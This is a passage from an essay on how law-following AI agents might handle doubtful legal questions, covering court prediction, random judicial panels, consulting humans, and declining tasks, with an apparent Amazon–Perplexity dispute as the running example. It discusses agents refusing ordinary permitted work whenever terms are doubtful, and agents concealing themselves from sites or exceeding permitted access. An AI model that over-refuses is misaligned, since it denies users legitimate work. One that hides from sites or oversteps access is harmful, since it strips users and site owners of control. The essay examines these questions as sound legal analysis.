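An agent that predicts a court's decision has less room to apply its own theories. This approach resembles the prediction theory of law, which Holmes made famous in "The Path of the Law" (1897). He advised people who wanted to know the law to view it like a bad man who cares only about what the courts will do to him. Hart objected that judges cannot find the law by predicting their own decisions, but this does not apply to an agent, because somebody else would decide its case.

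Holmes's bad man can ignore a wrong that nobody will discover, but a law-following agent would have to predict what a court would decide if someone brought the case, whether or not anyone will. Otherwise it could treat small thefts as lawful because the victims would never sue.

O'Keefe and colleagues also raise the problem of questions that never reach a court. On these questions, an agent has no ruling to learn from and no later judgment to correct it. It can still make a prediction from similar cases, but nobody can check the prediction's accuracy. Published judgments also give it an incomplete picture because, as Lawfare notes, judicial opinions often deliberately leave out parts of the reasoning that produced them.

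The agent must also decide which court to predict. In January 2026, an agent that correctly predicted Judge Chesney's ruling would have refused the order for coffee filters, while one that correctly predicted the Ninth Circuit's ruling would have accepted it, at least as far as the hacking statute was concerned. Predicting the highest court likely to consider the point makes sense, since lower courts would have to follow its ruling. But the Ninth Circuit found that none of the earlier cases was a perfect match, so even a good forecaster could not have been very confident.

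Suppose the agent thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the appeal court would allow the purchase. It would go ahead if its developer had told it to follow the more likely outcome, and refuse if the developer required 90 per cent confidence. Neither threshold comes from the statute. A developer could reasonably demand more confidence when a mistake would do serious harm, but someone still has to decide how much more.

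O'Keefe and colleagues draw on the "*Erie* guess" to limit what a fair prediction may take into account. In an *Erie* guess, a federal judge tries to predict how a state's highest court would decide an open point of state law. The judge is expected to use that court's past decisions and reasoning, and should not simply count its members' political allegiances. A model might learn from thousands of judgments that one judge usually favours large companies. If it used that pattern, its advice would change when a different judge took over the case, even though the law had not changed.

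This restriction may make the agent's predictions less accurate, but it keeps them based more on law than on courthouse gossip. It also restores some of the choice that prediction removed, because when the permitted materials support both answers, the agent has to weigh them much as it would in forming its own view.

Individual judges also gain unusual power when AI agents act on predictions of their rulings. People learn of a ruling gradually and respond differently, but every agent that predicts the same court's rulings could change its conduct within hours. O'Keefe and colleagues propose randomly drawn panels of judges, so that one judge cannot redirect every agent. Random selection would also make it harder for litigants to choose a judge who already agrees with them.

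Panels work best against eccentric views. If 5 per cent of judges hold such a view, a majority will hold it on only about 0.7 per cent of randomly chosen panels of three. If judges divide 60 to 40 on a question, the minority view will still prevail on about 35 per cent of panels of three and 27 per cent of panels of nine. Judges may often divide this way on questions that the law leaves open.

Such panels could still be useful, because their members could have authority the agent lacks. A legislature would have to decide whether their rulings would bind only the parties, all agents, or everyone. In the United States, it would also face a constitutional difficulty, since federal courts decide actual disputes and do not give advisory opinions.

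### Asking a human

An agent that asks a human leaves the legal choice to that person, but it still has to recognise that the law is doubtful, choose whom to ask and explain the problem. If it wrongly thinks a point is settled, it won't ask.

In January, a competent lawyer could have told the customer that Amazon was suing over similar conduct and that *Power Ventures* gave Amazon a serious argument, but the advice would probably have cost more than the coffee filters. Lawfare reports the concern that consulting lawyers about every legal question would make agents far less efficient. It would be much cheaper for a developer to get one opinion and use it for all its customers. But then a single private reading of the law would govern all their purchases, with the consequences that critics of lawmaking by scale fear.

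The customer can decide whether to take a legal risk herself, even though she cannot settle what the hacking statute means. The Ninth Circuit's ruling made her decision more important, because it treated her as the person who accesses Amazon's computers. In comments on McCarthy's post, the internet-law scholar Eric Goldman asks where users stand legally if Perplexity is not responsible. Amazon might bring claims against them under the hacking statutes or other legal theories.

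Amazon has since given customers a clearer warning. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin quotes a popup telling users that access by an unauthorised agent violates Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". An agent that encounters this message should tell its user that Amazon has prohibited the agent's access and that she may be breaking a contract by continuing. She may not know this, and if the agent only asks "Shall I continue?", she will probably approve without thinking.

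If her only legal problem is that contract, she is well placed to decide, since she is a party to it and bears the risk. She could also order the coffee filters herself in a few minutes. Her consent matters less when other people would bear the harm. Amazon accuses Muse of capturing customers' credentials, for example, while Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. If an agent did expose other customers' data, one customer could not consent to that for them.

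Asking the user is also a weak safeguard when the user is the person the law should restrain. O'Keefe and colleagues particularly worry about government agents, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. Suppose an official tells an agent to search citizens' private messages under a statute that may not allow it. If the agent asks that official whether the search is lawful, the official will probably tell it to proceed. The agent needs to ask someone independent, such as a court or an agency lawyer who does not answer to the official.

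### Declining to act

Article 4 of the French Civil Code forbids judges to refuse a case because the law is unclear. An AI agent generally has no such duty, so it can decline to act and leave the question to others. Declining still involves a choice, because the agent must decide how much doubt is enough to justify refusing. If it refused whenever a website's terms might prohibit something, it would be of little use.

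Lawfare's report compares automated compliance with perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they approve of the law. It gives the example of European data protection rules, which officials enforce selectively. Comprehensive automated monitoring could make rarely enforced rules stricter in practice than legislators intended. Website terms raise a similar problem. Goldman worries that more contractual barriers could complicate ordinary activities, because people would have to research whether they had permission to visit each service. An agent could read all those terms, but if it refused to act whenever a clause was doubtful, companies would gain more control than they could probably get by suing their customers.

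Refusals can also prevent courts from settling the question. If Perplexity and every other developer had withdrawn when Amazon objected, Amazon would have got what it wanted without proving that the hacking statute supported it, and the Ninth Circuit would have had no appeal to decide. Its judges thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost reports, and universal refusal would have had similar effects.

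Declining makes more sense when acting could cause serious, irreversible harm. An agent with doubtful authority to destroy a person's only medical records should wait, even if it thinks the destruction is probably lawful. But inaction can also cause harm. If an agent that pays disability benefits stops paying whenever a statute is unclear, people may be unable to buy food while they wait for a ruling. The agent should instead quickly refer the case to an official with the power to pay.

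An agent can sometimes decline only part of a task. In January, it could have compared the prices of coffee filters on other sites and left the customer to log in to Amazon and place the order herself. That would have been less convenient for her, but it would have kept the agent out of her account.

The agent could also have identified itself to Amazon. A site that knows an agent is present can object, and a court can rule if the dispute continues. Amazon accused Perplexity of concealing its agents, and it now makes a similar complaint about Muse. But a site may shut out an agent that identifies itself, whether or not the law would have required the agent to leave. The customer could challenge that refusal in court, but few people would do so over a purchase as small as coffee filters.
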